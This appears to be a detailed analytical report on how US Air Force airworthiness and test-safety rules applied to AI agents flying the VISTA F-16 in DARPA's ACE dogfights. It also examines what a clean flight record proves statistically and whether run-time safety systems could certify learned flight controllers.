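Even with VISTA's trips, safety pilots and training rules in place, flying an agent required two approvals, as US Air Force test flights do. The airworthiness approval covers the aircraft, and the test approval covers what the crew plans to do with it. Different people grant them, and a software change may affect one without affecting the other.

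### Who may approve the aircraft

The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2013) requires an airworthiness assessment for every aircraft, including test aircraft, that the department owns, leases, operates, uses, designs or modifies. Each military service appoints an airworthiness authority, normally a general or admiral, and a technical authority whose engineers can assess aircraft independently. The office that manages the process must be far enough removed from the aircraft's program to judge objectively.

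The Air Force implements this directive through Instruction 62-601. The version in force during the dogfights dates from June 2022, and the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024) combines it with a later amendment. The general in charge of Air Force Materiel Command oversees airworthiness as a whole. The director of engineering at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center is the Technical Airworthiness Authority, who assesses designs and issues approvals.

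The aircraft's chief engineer has to make the case for approval, starting with a certification basis, a list of the safety criteria that apply to the aircraft, taken from the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. A compliance report then lists the evidence for each criterion and the hazards that arise where the aircraft falls short. Independent specialists check the report. Before the Technical Airworthiness Authority signs, the program manager must also find an official with the power to accept the remaining risk, so the engineer who judges the design does not decide alone whether to accept that risk.

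The Technical Airworthiness Authority can delegate some of these powers. At the Air Force Test Center, which includes the Test Pilot School, the delegated technical authorities are a director of engineering and, below the director, chief engineers. The center's *Airworthiness* (2025) contains the local instruction of September 2020, which applied throughout the ACE flights. A chief engineer first judges whether a temporary modification made for a test affects airworthiness. If it does not, the work continues under the test site's ordinary modification process.

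If the modification does affect airworthiness but is less hazardous, the Test Center's director of engineering can approve it, along with any new flight release that the chief engineer drafts. The Test Center sends more hazardous modifications, which it calls "reportable", to the engineers responsible for that type of aircraft.

The Air Force has since changed these rules twice. An amendment of 5 April 2024, four weeks before Kendall's flight, reduced the number of times senior officials had to accept a new design's risks during testing. For experiments, it planned to let organisations such as the Test Center handle assessment, acceptance and approval within their own chain of command. A full revision of Instruction 62-601 followed on 30 June 2025. That September, the Test Center allowed its chief engineers to issue flight releases themselves for modifications that meet all the handbook's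 criteria. Those powers were in place by VISTA's flights in April 2026 but did not exist at the time of the dogfights.

### Type certificate and flight release

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022) describes two kinds of approval:

| | Military Type Certificate | Military Flight Release |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The design substantially meets its certification basis | The configuration does not substantially meet its certification basis |
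| Usual purpose | Normal service | Flight testing, or service without a type certificate |
| What it covers | The configuration and service life of the design | Stated configurations and uses |
| Limits | The design's operating limits and service life | Added restrictions, and an expiry date or event |
| Remaining risk | A serious or high risk normally rules out the certificate | An official may accept such a risk for the period of the release |

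A test configuration needs a flight release even when the standard aircraft already has a type certificate, so VISTA needed approval as modified despite the F-16's long service. A release for testing usually limits flying to the approved test plans, pilot training and trips between airfields.

A flight release records that an aircraft falls short of its certification basis and states the conditions under which it may still fly. Engineers can limit their assessment to those conditions. *Military Flight Release (MFR)* (2011), an older Aeronautical Systems Center bulletin, gives the example of an aircraft that will carry a bomb or similar load during a test but not drop it. Engineers have to show that the aircraft can carry the load safely, but they can leave out evidence about releasing it.

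The same logic suits VISTA. Engineers could assess whether the aircraft can safely carry an agent that the trips and the safety pilot can disconnect, without determining whether the agent could fly safely on its own. Regulators would have to determine that before issuing a type certificate for an aircraft that depended on the agent.

### The safety review

An airworthy aircraft can still fly a dangerous test, so the test team also needs approval for its plans. A technical review board examines the test's method, and a safety review board examines its hazards. Thurling and Landers show that VISTA's test plans already went through both boards in 2001.

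The Air Force Test Center's test safety review policy (2022) requires safety reviewers to have no stake in the test's success and no direct responsibility for writing the plan. They must include at least one technical specialist and one person with experience of operating similar tests. The officer who will approve the test should normally stay away from the meeting, to avoid influencing the board. For simpler, lower-risk tests, the two boards can meet together, or the safety reviewers can work by email.

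The test team lists the hazards that the test adds to normal flying, with their causes and the precautions against them. The reviewers then judge how severe an accident could be and how likely it is with all the precautions in place. The overall rating must be at least as high as that of the worst hazard, and it can be higher because the reviewers also consider the test's complexity and what the policy calls "unknown unknowns".

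| Rating | Risk after all precautions | Chance of an accident, if it could kill someone or destroy the aircraft | Who approves the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Significant | More than 1 in 1,000 | Test Center commander, who may delegate to a test wing commander |
| Medium | Greater than normal | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Group commander |
| Low | Little or no greater than normal operations | Less than 1 in a million | Squadron commander |
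| Negligible | Equivalent to routine operations | Not available for such a hazard | Squadron commander |

The chance in the third column applies to the whole period for which the commander accepts the risk, not to each flight. The ranks are minimums, since a commander may pass the decision up a level.

The Test Center issued this version of the policy on 23 November 2022, eight days before the first ACE flight. The board for the December flights had probably already met under the previous version, which defined severity and probability somewhat differently. The new version applied throughout the 2023 campaign.

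### What "low risk" meant

Gray told The Air Current that every flight test had been "low risk", meaning that the danger was "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". His description is slightly stronger than the Test Center's definition of low risk, which also includes tests that are a little riskier than normal operations.

His wording is even closer to the definition of negligible risk, but the flights would not have met the policy's example of a negligible-risk test. In that example, existing crew training is sufficient, and a failure of the equipment under test never forces the crew to use abnormal or emergency procedures. VISTA's safety pilots needed special training, and a trip could return control to them with the jet in an unusual attitude.

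A low risk rating applies to the test with its precautions in place, so it does not imply that the agent was reliable. A test of the same agent could be high risk without the trips or the safety pilot.

The rating is easy to understand for excessive g, which the trips were built to prevent, but harder to understand for the nose-to-nose passes, because a collision could kill three people and the trips did not monitor the other jet. Under the policy, reviewers can give such a hazard a low rating only if they estimate its probability at less than one in a million. If one approval covered 100 close passes, the average probability per pass would have to be below one in 100 million.

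The reviewers may have believed that the altitude and separation rules, the build-up and the pilots in both jets made a collision that unlikely. The policy lets reviewers use descriptions instead of numbers, because teams can rarely calculate such small probabilities for new systems. The lowest band is for accidents so unlikely that reviewers may assume they will not happen. One of the examples for this band is a test within design limits that normal operating procedures already cover.

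Alternatively, they may not have counted collision as a hazard of the test. The policy covers hazards that the test adds, and fighter pilots already risk colliding when they practise dogfighting. "Low risk" would then mean only that the agent added little to a danger the Air Force already accepts. Even that weaker claim would require evidence that the agent keeps its distance about as reliably as a human pilot.

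The hazard analyses for the September 2023 flights would show which reasoning the board used. Gray's statement is good evidence of how the Test Center classified the flights, but without those analyses it supports only weak conclusions about how likely a collision was.

### How agents could change within hours

AFRL updated its agents within hours, which seems hard to reconcile with Instruction 62-601. Under the instruction, any change to the function of in-service software is a modification, and retraining an agent changes how it behaves. The Department of the Air Force also requires the chief engineer to assess whether each change in configuration, use or operating limits affects airworthiness.

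The most likely explanation is that reviewers based their approval on the aircraft, its safety trips and its limits, and treated the agent as something engineers could replace. VISTA was built for this kind of replacement, as Thurling and Landers explained in 2001.

The rules allow several ways to reach that result. A flight release can cover more than one configuration if engineers have assessed them all, so VISTA's release could have covered any agent subject to the trips. A chief engineer could have decided once that replacing the agent did not affect airworthiness, so later replacements would not have needed to go through the airworthiness process. The Test Center could also have kept an engineer available to assess each new version on the day.

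The Air Force Research Laboratory's rules give some support to the view that new agents did not count as a new configuration. For aircraft flown by or for the laboratory, *AFRL Airworthiness* (2017) requires a new assessment and authorisation after a configuration change or a significant change to the test plan. People used to that rule would probably not have described the updates as free of airworthiness issues if each one had required a new assessment. This is only indirect evidence, because the Test Pilot School manages VISTA and the Test Center has its own rules.

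The test approval also had to remain valid after each update. Crews fly from test cards, which list the steps of each test and need approval in advance. A new agent could fly the same cards within the same safety plan. The November 2022 policy also let the approving officer agree in advance to later changes within the scope of the safety plan, but an independent safety officer or the chair of the safety board still had to confirm that each change was minor.

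The policy also requires the team to stop the related test points and consult an independent safety officer if a flight exceeds a safety limit, differs from the simulation in an unfavourable way, or shows that a precaution has failed. Once the safety officer has confirmed the problem, only the officer who approved the test, or someone more senior, can let those points resume. Hefron did not say whether any of the differences he reported between simulation and flight led to such a stop.

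The speed of the updates, the general rules and the trips are all documented, but it is an inference that what links them is an approval that did not depend on the particular agent. The published accounts of ACE do not quote VISTA's flight release or safety plan, and the Air Force may never have made either public.

The release would show whether this inference is right, because it has to refer to a document that identifies every configuration the release covers. The inference is wrong if that document lists each agent by version, and probably right if it describes the safety trips and the connection through which any agent sends commands.

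Even then, the reasoning would not apply to all the software the teams changed. Engineers would have good reason to separately assess any change to the link between the experimental computers and the flight control computer, because an error there might affect the disconnect.

### Which changes would need new approval

If a retrained agent flies the same test points within the same limits, a flight release that covers agents in general remains valid. The safety plan also remains valid as long as the new agent creates no new hazard, but that is difficult to know in advance. For example, if the old agent attacked from behind and the new one has learned to attack head-on, the new agent could stay within every g and altitude limit and still make a collision more likely.

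The Air Force Test Center treats a newly identified hazard as a major change, which requires a new independent review and the approving officer's signature. This rule doesn't cover hazards that nobody has noticed, so a cautious safety plan would make each retrained agent repeat the build-up.

Now suppose the agent stays the same, but engineers raise the trip's g limit from 6.8 to 7.5, so that it disconnects the agent later. This would almost certainly need new approval, because the trip is part of the reason for letting an unproven agent fly. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center requires a new airworthiness approval, from the original issuing authority or a higher one, whenever the documented configuration, restrictions, intended use or accepted risks change. A delegated engineer who set the original restriction can handle the change, provided it creates no serious or high risk.

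The safety board would also have to review the new threshold, because changing a precaution normally counts as a major change to the safety plan. So changing one number in the trip system could require more approval than replacing every weight in the agent's network.

Lowering the threshold would usually be simpler, because a team can fly well inside its approved limits without a new release. But the team would still have to consider whether more frequent trips could give the safety pilot control at a bad moment, such as during a close pass.

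Moving the same agent to an aircraft without trips would require the most work. VISTA's release would not apply, because a release covers stated configurations and, according to the 2011 bulletin, typically names the individual aircraft. Without the trips, the reasoning behind that release would not apply either, so engineers would have to show that the agent itself stays within safe limits or fit another independent system to keep it there. The agent's flights on VISTA would be useful evidence of how it behaves, but they took place with the trips ready to intervene.

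If the aircraft's safety depended on the agent, engineers would also have to decide which software criteria the agent should meet. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center issued an advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), five weeks before the first ACE flights. It describes what program offices should expect when they adapt the handbook's criteria to AI of this kind, but it does not grant approval.

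The safety board would also have to review the test again, and might no longer rate it low risk. Under these rules, the F-16 that an agent flew at Eglin in July 2026 needed its own airworthiness approval, regardless of what protections the VENOM engineers had fitted or how well agents had flown on VISTA.

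## How much the flight record says about reliability

The ACE flights give some evidence of how reliable the agents themselves were, but accounts of their clean record tend not to distinguish between a pilot disconnecting the agent, an automatic trip, a stopped engagement and a broken training rule.

### Takeovers, trips, stops and violations

Kohler said that no pilot had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Hefron said the same of the flights leading up to them. But whether a pilot "had to" do so is partly a matter of judgement. Crews routinely took back control at the end of a run, and a pilot who ended one slightly early because an approach looked wrong might not have counted it as a takeover.

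Officials also report no violations of the training rules "in this test campaign". The statement comes from a DARPA video. The War Zone could not identify the speaker, but the news site The Debrief names him as Valpiani. The video covers 2023, so the claim does not extend to Kendall's flight in May 2024. On that flight the two jets raced "within 1,000 feet of each other", according to KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*, a version of Copp's report. Shield AI gives 1,000 feet as the minimum separation. If both figures are exact, the jets broke that limit, but a reporter's round number is weak evidence of a violation, and the team may have been using a different limit by then.

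The official accounts give no count of automatic trips, which could have happened without any pilot takeover, or of stopped engagements.

The two missing counts, trips and stops, would probably be the most informative. These events should be much more common than accidents, so even a few flights could reveal a pattern. An agent that broke no rules but tripped the monitors forty times would be very different from one that never came near a limit. According to Defense One, Valpiani said the agents had shown "some behaviors that are different than what we expect to see", and that what mattered was whether they achieved their objectives within the rules.

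### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an event has the same probability p on every flight, and that one flight does not affect the next. The chance of n flights without the event is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no takeovers in 21 flights, the 95% upper confidence bound on the takeover rate is about 13%, so the record cannot rule out an agent that needs a takeover on one flight in eight.

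The equivalent bound for flying time is about 3 divided by the number of hours:

| Record without an event | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 21 flights | 13% per flight |
| 17 hours | 0.18 per hour |
| 150 hours | 0.02 per hour |
| 300,000 hours | 0.00001 per hour |

Lockheed Martin's figure of 17 hours for December 2022 may overstate how long agents were in control. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* describes flight tests "over a 17-hr. period". That averages about 1.4 hours for each of the 12 flights, long enough to be the whole flight, including the take-off and landing that the crew flew by hand. If agents had control for half that time, the bound would double to about 0.35 per hour. Some of the hours also belonged to AFRL's separate program.

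For comparison, the F-16 has had roughly three serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours over its service life. The bound on the takeover rate from the 17 hours is several thousand times higher. The two rates measure different things, since a takeover may prevent an accident and many takeovers happen when there would have been no accident anyway. The comparison still gives an idea of how little flying there has been.

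To show that an agent causes fewer than one serious accident per 100,000 hours, a test team would need about 300,000 flight hours without such an accident. Host (2021) reported that the Test Pilot School wanted to fly VISTA around 150 hours a year after its upgrade. At that rate the test would take 2,000 years, even if the school stopped using the aircraft to train students. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

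A large fleet could build up flight hours much faster. A thousand aircraft flying 300 hours each would log 300,000 hours in a year, but the Air Force would have to put the agent into service first.

### Why even these bounds are generous

Several developers supplied agents for the 21 flights, and engineers changed the software almost daily, but the calculation treats the flights as repeated trials of one agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. They conclude that the way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

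On that view, only flights since the last significant change should count. Five clean flights by the final version would give an upper bound of 45% on the chance of failure per flight, and one clean flight would give 95%.

Even as a test of the development process, the flight record supports only modest confidence that the next agent will behave well. Littlewood and Strigini also consider this kind of argument, which treats a run of well-behaved agents as evidence about the process that produced them. If someone starts with no opinion about a process and sees it succeed n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Four developers flew agents in December 2022. Even if all four agents were fully successful, the expected chance of success for a fifth would be only 5/6, or 83%.

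The bounds also apply only to flights like the ones in the test. The team chose the starting positions, and the opponent shared its position and followed the training rules. A different opponent or a failed data link could produce a different failure rate, and the formula gives no way to calculate it.

The flights were probably not independent either. Consecutive flights may have used similar set-ups, so a second clean flight may have added little evidence to the first. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a longer run of successes can eventually reduce confidence that the software is good enough, if the other evidence is weak and the assessor makes the most cautious assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. One explanation is that when failures come in clusters, even unreliable software can have long runs of successes.

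### The limits of testing

The problem of measuring reliability by testing is much older than learned agents. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

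They also asked whether engineers could shorten the test by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the common faults show up early and the remaining ones rarely cause a failure.

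ACE's quick cycle of flying and fixing is a good reason to expect later agents to be better than earlier ones, but it would be harder to predict how reliable they will be. Models that extrapolate reliability from a history of failures and repairs require the times between failures, which ACE has not published. They also assume that a repair removes one fault without affecting the rest of the program, but retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere.

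A fighter need not meet a one-in-a-billion standard. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because the technology that protects a crew from the enemy can make the aircraft itself less safe. But testing is slow even for modest targets. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, they calculate the chance that software will run for another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, as

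t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 17 clean hours, the chance of another 17 clean hours is 50%. The chance of 150 clean hours, a year of VISTA's planned flying, is about 10%.

An assessor usually knows something beforehand, for example from reviewing the design. Conservative Bayesian inference, a newer approach, uses that knowledge without requiring a complete set of prior beliefs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the least favourable complete set of prior beliefs consistent with those.

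Suppose, as an illustration, that a reviewer is 90% sure an agent will never break a separation rule, and wants to know whether the chance of a violation is at most 1% per flight. In the worst case, the other 10% of the reviewer's belief sits just above 1%, where a bad agent is most likely to get through the test unnoticed. After 21 clean flights, the reviewer's confidence is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99²¹) ≈ 0.92

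The flights have raised it from 90% to 92%. After 300 clean flights by the same agent, it would be 99.5%.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) extends this approach to calculate the worst-case chance that software will keep running without failure. These methods make better use of a short test, but most of the confidence in the example existed before the first flight. That confidence would have to come from design reviews, analysis or simulation, which can mislead. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) warns that expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

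### Whether simulated fights can fill the gap

Supporters can answer that the agents gained most of their experience in simulation. Hefron said the agents had learned by running "billions" of simulations. A billion independent engagements without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about three in a billion per engagement.

However, those billions came largely from training, in which the agent fails often and changes constantly. A reviewer could count only engagements flown by the finished agent after training. At Shield AI's rate of millions of dogfights a day, three million test engagements would take a few days at most. If none failed, the bound on the failure rate would be one in a million per engagement.

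In a 2011 follow-up to their paper, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing practical. They argued that the main doubts then shift to the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is correct. They also denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

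The oracle, the check that decides whether a test run passed, is a serious concern for dogfighting. The 2020 contest did not score collisions, so even a million wins would not show how often an agent would have hit the other jet. Before simulated fights could count as evidence about collisions, the simulator would have to record every breach of the separation rule, and reviewers would have to check that it did so correctly.

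The simulated situations would also have to match those the agent will meet, in roughly the right proportions. Agents trained in a league mostly fight other agents, which may never make the mistakes a tired human pilot makes. The simulations would have to cover late position reports, gusts and worn actuators too, including rare combinations of them.

The simulated aircraft also has to respond enough like the real one. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a method for calculating, for each state and command, a limit on how far a model's prediction can differ from the average response of the system it represents, and how confident an engineer can be in that limit. The chances of error add up across the variables. Search's F-16 model has 13 equations, so if the limit for each had a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the guaranteed confidence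 in all 13 together would be 93.5%.

More runs in the same simulator cannot remove that uncertainty. If a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulator models close passes incorrectly, the chance will still be 5% after another billion runs.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use statistical checks to test a trained network across a defined operating region, and use any safety violations to improve it. For a simulated quadrotor drone, this gave a safe region 224 times larger than mathematical proof could certify. They also ran physical experiments, some with severe disturbances. Their work is a reason to take simulation seriously, although a single drone is a far easier case than two fighters manoeuvring against each other.

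The ACE flights could be more useful for checking the simulator than for adding to a count of clean flights. An official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's program told the lab that flying the agents was critical "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". Each flight produces thousands of measurements that engineers can compare with the simulator's predictions, so 21 flights could be a substantial test of the flight model. But the training rules kept the jets apart, so the flights produced little data on near-collisions, where an error in the simulator could matter most.

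## Whether a learned controller can be certified through its safety system

In DARPA's video about the 2023 flights, Valpiani said there was no civil or military way to certify machine-learning agents for systems that safe flight depends on. This seems to conflict with his statement at the end of the video, reported by The War Zone, that the team had "created a pathway for others" who want to use machine learning in aircraft and spacecraft.

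Both can be true because the first statement is about certification and the second is about building and testing. ACE showed other teams how to fly an unproven agent by choosing an aircraft that can disconnect it, flying over a test range with trained pilots, and seeking approval for the protected aircraft instead of the agent. A team could do all of this and still have no finding that the agent is safe for service.

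On the civil side, the first statement still holds in December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. It began by studying why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI in safety-critical systems, according to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The committee is now writing a standard for machine learning, ED-324. A briefing by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Regulators would then have to accept it as a way of meeting their rules. EASA, the European Union's regulator, has also managed a two-year research project on how applicants could show compliance, described in its *Artificial Intelligence*. Military certification is harder to judge from outside,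 because the Air Force has rewritten its airworthiness instruction since Valpiani spoke. In July 2026 DARPA quoted him, by then a brigadier general, as saying that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. That suggests the problem is still open, though he was not talking about the rules.

### The case for certifying the protection

ACE's method of testing agents could also be used to certify them if the protection that made the test flights acceptable were good enough for service. This is attractive because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Under run-time assurance, the controller carries out the mission while a completely independent system handles safety. Singletary and colleagues also see run-time assurance as a way to supervise controllers "for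 which safety is difficult to verify".

The argument has four premises:

1. The safety system is independent of the agent.
2. Engineers can verify the safety system by ordinary means.
3. The safety system covers every hazard that the agent can cause.
4. After the safety system acts, something safe takes over.

If all four are true, the agent cannot cause an accident whatever it does, so nobody has to certify the agent itself.

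Air forces already accept a similar arrangement with human pilots. No engineer can verify a pilot's reasoning, yet pilots fly certified fighters, and the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system corrects some of their mistakes. However, an air force also trains and examines its pilots before they fly its jets, and an agent certified only through its safety system would not have to pass such an examination.

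Some simple arithmetic shows how much the safety system could achieve. Suppose that the agent gets into danger d times per flight hour and that the safety system fails to deal with a fraction m of those dangers. If the failures are independent,

accidents per hour = d × m

If an agent got into danger once every 10 hours and its safety system missed one danger in 10,000, it would have one accident per 100,000 hours. The F-16 has had about three accidents per 100,000 hours. Demonstrating the agent's lower rate by flying it would take centuries on one aircraft, but engineers can test a safety monitor's response thousands of times on the ground by feeding it artificial sensor readings.

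The same formula shows why the conclusion is too strong. If the agent got into danger once a minute, the same safety system would allow 600 accidents per 100,000 hours. If the safety system can fail, a certifying authority still needs evidence of how often the agent depends on it.

### Independence from the agent

VISTA supports the first premise well, because the trips and the pilot's disconnect lie between the agent and the control surfaces. The people who designed the trips in the 1990s knew nothing about the agents, so they could not have built the agent developers' mistaken assumptions into the trips. Gray told The Air Current that leaving the trips alone during the upgrade was "hugely important".

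The 2001 briefing by Thurling and Landers shows "safety trips" on the VSS cockpit menu. A reviewer would still have to check whether the crew could change the limits there or only read them. If the crew could change them, engineers would need to show that a fault in the VSS could not change them too.

An agent and its safety system can fail together even if they run on separate computers, because both may depend on the same information or the same person. Hobbs and colleagues list 14 common causes of danger for Have Leash, their proposed formation flight with a neural network. These include loss of GPS, loss of data from the other aircraft and loss of sensing, any of which could bring the jet too close to another aircraft or take it out of its airspace. If an agent and a geofence monitor both use GPS, they could both be wrong about the boundary at once.

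Such shared faults can cause most of the accidents. Suppose one makes both the agent and the safety system fail once in 10,000 hours. That adds 10 accidents per 100,000 hours to the single accident in the first example, and a more reliable monitor would hardly reduce the total of 11.

The list also includes a pilot who is distracted by the agent's behaviour, overloaded, disoriented or unconscious from high g, all of which the agent can cause. A safety pilot observes and judges independently of the agent but sits in the aircraft it is manoeuvring, so a violent manoeuvre can both create the danger and impair the pilot who has to respond.

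Engineers can answer much of this by choosing separate sensors for each hazard. A g monitor needs accelerometers but not GPS or a data link. In 2001, the VISTA had separate sets of rate gyros, which measure rotation, for the F-16's controls and the VSS. It is therefore reasonable to claim independence for the trips that monitor the aircraft's motion. The claim is weaker for trips that monitor separation from other aircraft, because they may depend on position reports that the agent also uses.

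### Verification by ordinary means

Most of VISTA's trips compare a measurement with a fixed limit. Engineers can test such a trip on the ground with values just below and just above the limit, check how quickly it responds, and repeat this for each of the 200 or more limits. They don't need to understand the neural network to do this, because the agent's reasoning plays no part in the comparison. The trips have also been in service for decades, which adds confidence that the tests did not miss something basic.

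But the trips are easy to verify partly because they do so little. To prevent a midair collision, a monitor has to predict two flight paths and choose an escape that the aircraft can fly in time. Guardrails also has to make predictions, which are only as accurate as its model of the aircraft. Engineers know how to test such systems, but testing them is more like validating a simulator than checking a threshold. Each additional hazard that the safety system has to guard against therefore makes the second premise harder to satisfy.

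The safety pilot presents a different difficulty. Hobbs and colleagues count the pilot as one of three run-time assurance systems in Have Leash, and call that one "nondeterministic", meaning that the same situation may not always produce the same response. This need not rule out certification, since aviation has long-standing ways to qualify pilots. But the evidence for VISTA's safety system then includes the pilot's selection, training and alertness on the day, which engineers cannot establish once for a whole fleet.

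### Covering every hazard

The third premise is the weakest for VISTA. Hobbs and colleagues identified six hazards for Have Leash. One was the loss of recorded test data. The other five are a useful checklist for ACE, although dogfighting is more dangerous than formation flying:

| Hazard | Main protection reported for the ACE flights |
|---|---|
| The aircraft loses control | Safety trips and the safety pilot |
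| A manoeuvre is too violent for the pilot or the airframe | Safety trips |
| The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the ground | Altitude and separation rules, and the pilots |
| The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace | Airspace limits, by a method officials have not explained |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned operation | None from the safety trips |

The trips deal with only the first two.

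Some dangers also have no natural threshold. Flying through the lead aircraft's jet wash for a moment may be harmless, but staying in it can damage the trailing jet or make it lose control. Hobbs and colleagues handle such cases with soft safety constraints, which are desirable but not strictly enforced. One would have the wingman keep 50 feet away from the path the lead flew in the previous minute. Another would have it close on the lead at less than 10 feet per second when 100 to 300 feet away.

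In this design, the agent learns in training to stay within these constraints, and the safety pilot watches for violations. Part of the protection therefore depends on what the agent has learned. If a certifying authority relied on that part, it would have to assess the agent, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

A defender can reply that an aircraft endangers people in only a few physical ways, such as hitting something, breaking up or injuring the crew. A safety system that prevents those outcomes works whatever the cause, so it does not need a list of every mistake an agent might make.

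That reply is convincing in simple surroundings. Have Leash would have flown by day, in clear weather, with two aircraft, no opponent and no other traffic nearby except a photo aircraft. An altitude floor would have ruled out hitting the ground. If anything unexpected happened, the pilots would have ended the test. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that an operational system would need a larger analysis. Full coverage is plausible in the test because the plan removes hazards, most of which a fighter in service would face.

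### What takes over

On VISTA, the safety pilot takes over if there is time to act. In 2001, Thurling and Landers recommended VISTA for testing the software of uncrewed aircraft because a pilot on board could take over after failures. This allowed "reduced verification and validation", made it simpler to work out where wreckage might fall, and removed the need for a flight termination system, which deliberately ends the flight of an uncrewed aircraft that goes astray. Since the pilot's presence partly justified the lighter checks on experimental software, a certifying authority could not extend them to an aircraft without a pilot merely because it had similar electronic trips.

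#### VENOM: one pilot and a switch

The F-16s of VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) keep the pilot but lack VISTA's special simulation system. The Air Force is converting six single-seat F-16Cs, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026). The first flights, in June 2026, checked that the aircraft still worked safely with its new equipment. An agent flew the aircraft in July. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) describes a single test pilot on board, whereas VISTA carried two people. Svan (2026) reports that the pilot handled the take-off and was ready to take over while the agent flew most of the flight.

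VENOM seems to protect against violent manoeuvres by containing the agent's commands. In April 2025, Major Trent McMullen of the 40th Flight Test Squadron described planned hardware tests that would use an F-16 simulator to confirm that the agent could not "break the aircraft or pilot". King explains in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that the agent was to stay inside its limits and the flight envelope regardless of the commands given to it. The engineers also planned to study aggressive manoeuvres within the pilot's physical limits, since an airframe can survive g-forces that leave its pilot unable to take over.

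The unchanged part of the jet also helps the case for certification. DARPA says the conversion automated the flight controls and sensors without altering the F-16's core software. King writes that a new auto-throttle lets the agent regulate the control surfaces and thrust, while The Aviationist says the flight control computer handles the surfaces. The agent probably commands a manoeuvre and the F-16's own computer calculates how to fly it, which would make both accounts right. If so, the ordinary limits on how hard a pilot can manoeuvre should apply to the agent too.

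This containment partly avoids the problem of handing over control. If an agent requests 12 g and the computer allows only what the aircraft and pilot can withstand, the flight continues and nobody has to recover from a sudden disconnection. The published accounts do not describe automatic trips like VISTA's. They say the pilot can stop the agent with a switch in response to dangers that the built-in limits don't cover, such as another aircraft in the way.

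How quickly the switch is used in a VENOM F-16 depends on one pilot, who also has to fly, watch the agent and keep track of other traffic. The pilot does take back a familiar aircraft, because a VENOM F-16 handles like an F-16 throughout, while VISTA may stop imitating another aircraft after a trip and return to its own handling. The pilot can also start and stop specific algorithms, according to Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, who commanded one of the test squadrons. That is useful as long as the display shows clearly which ones are still running, which the XQ-58A's display did not.

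VENOM is good evidence that ACE's approach to testing can work on a standard fighter. It also supports leaving proven flight software alone and adding the agent through a limited connection. The fourth premise still involves a human, however. When the first aircraft arrived, Gagnon said the aircraft would never fly "without a human component".

DARPA also plans to use the fleet for combat beyond visual range with several aircraft at once. By April 2025, the simulations had moved from one-on-one to two-on-two fights, and engineers can run one scenario 1,000 times to study how the agents' decisions vary. In such combat, a separation monitor designed for a single opponent would have to track several aircraft, any of which might turn into the escape path it had chosen.

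#### Aircraft with nobody on board

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters and take directions from their pilots. In 2024 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand within a decade. They are the clearest test of whether a safe backup can take over from a learned controller, because they carry no safety pilot.

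Their design separates two kinds of software:

| | Flight autonomy | Mission autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Taking off, following a flight path and landing | Turning a person's basic directions into complex action |
| Supplier for the YFQ-42A | General Atomics, the aircraft's maker | Collins Aerospace |
| Supplier for the YFQ-44A | Anduril, the aircraft's maker | Shield AI |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* describes this division, which resembles the one in ACE between the agent and the conventional flight controls. Shield AI supplied agents for both ACE and CCA, but the Air Force has not said how much of the CCA mission software is learned.

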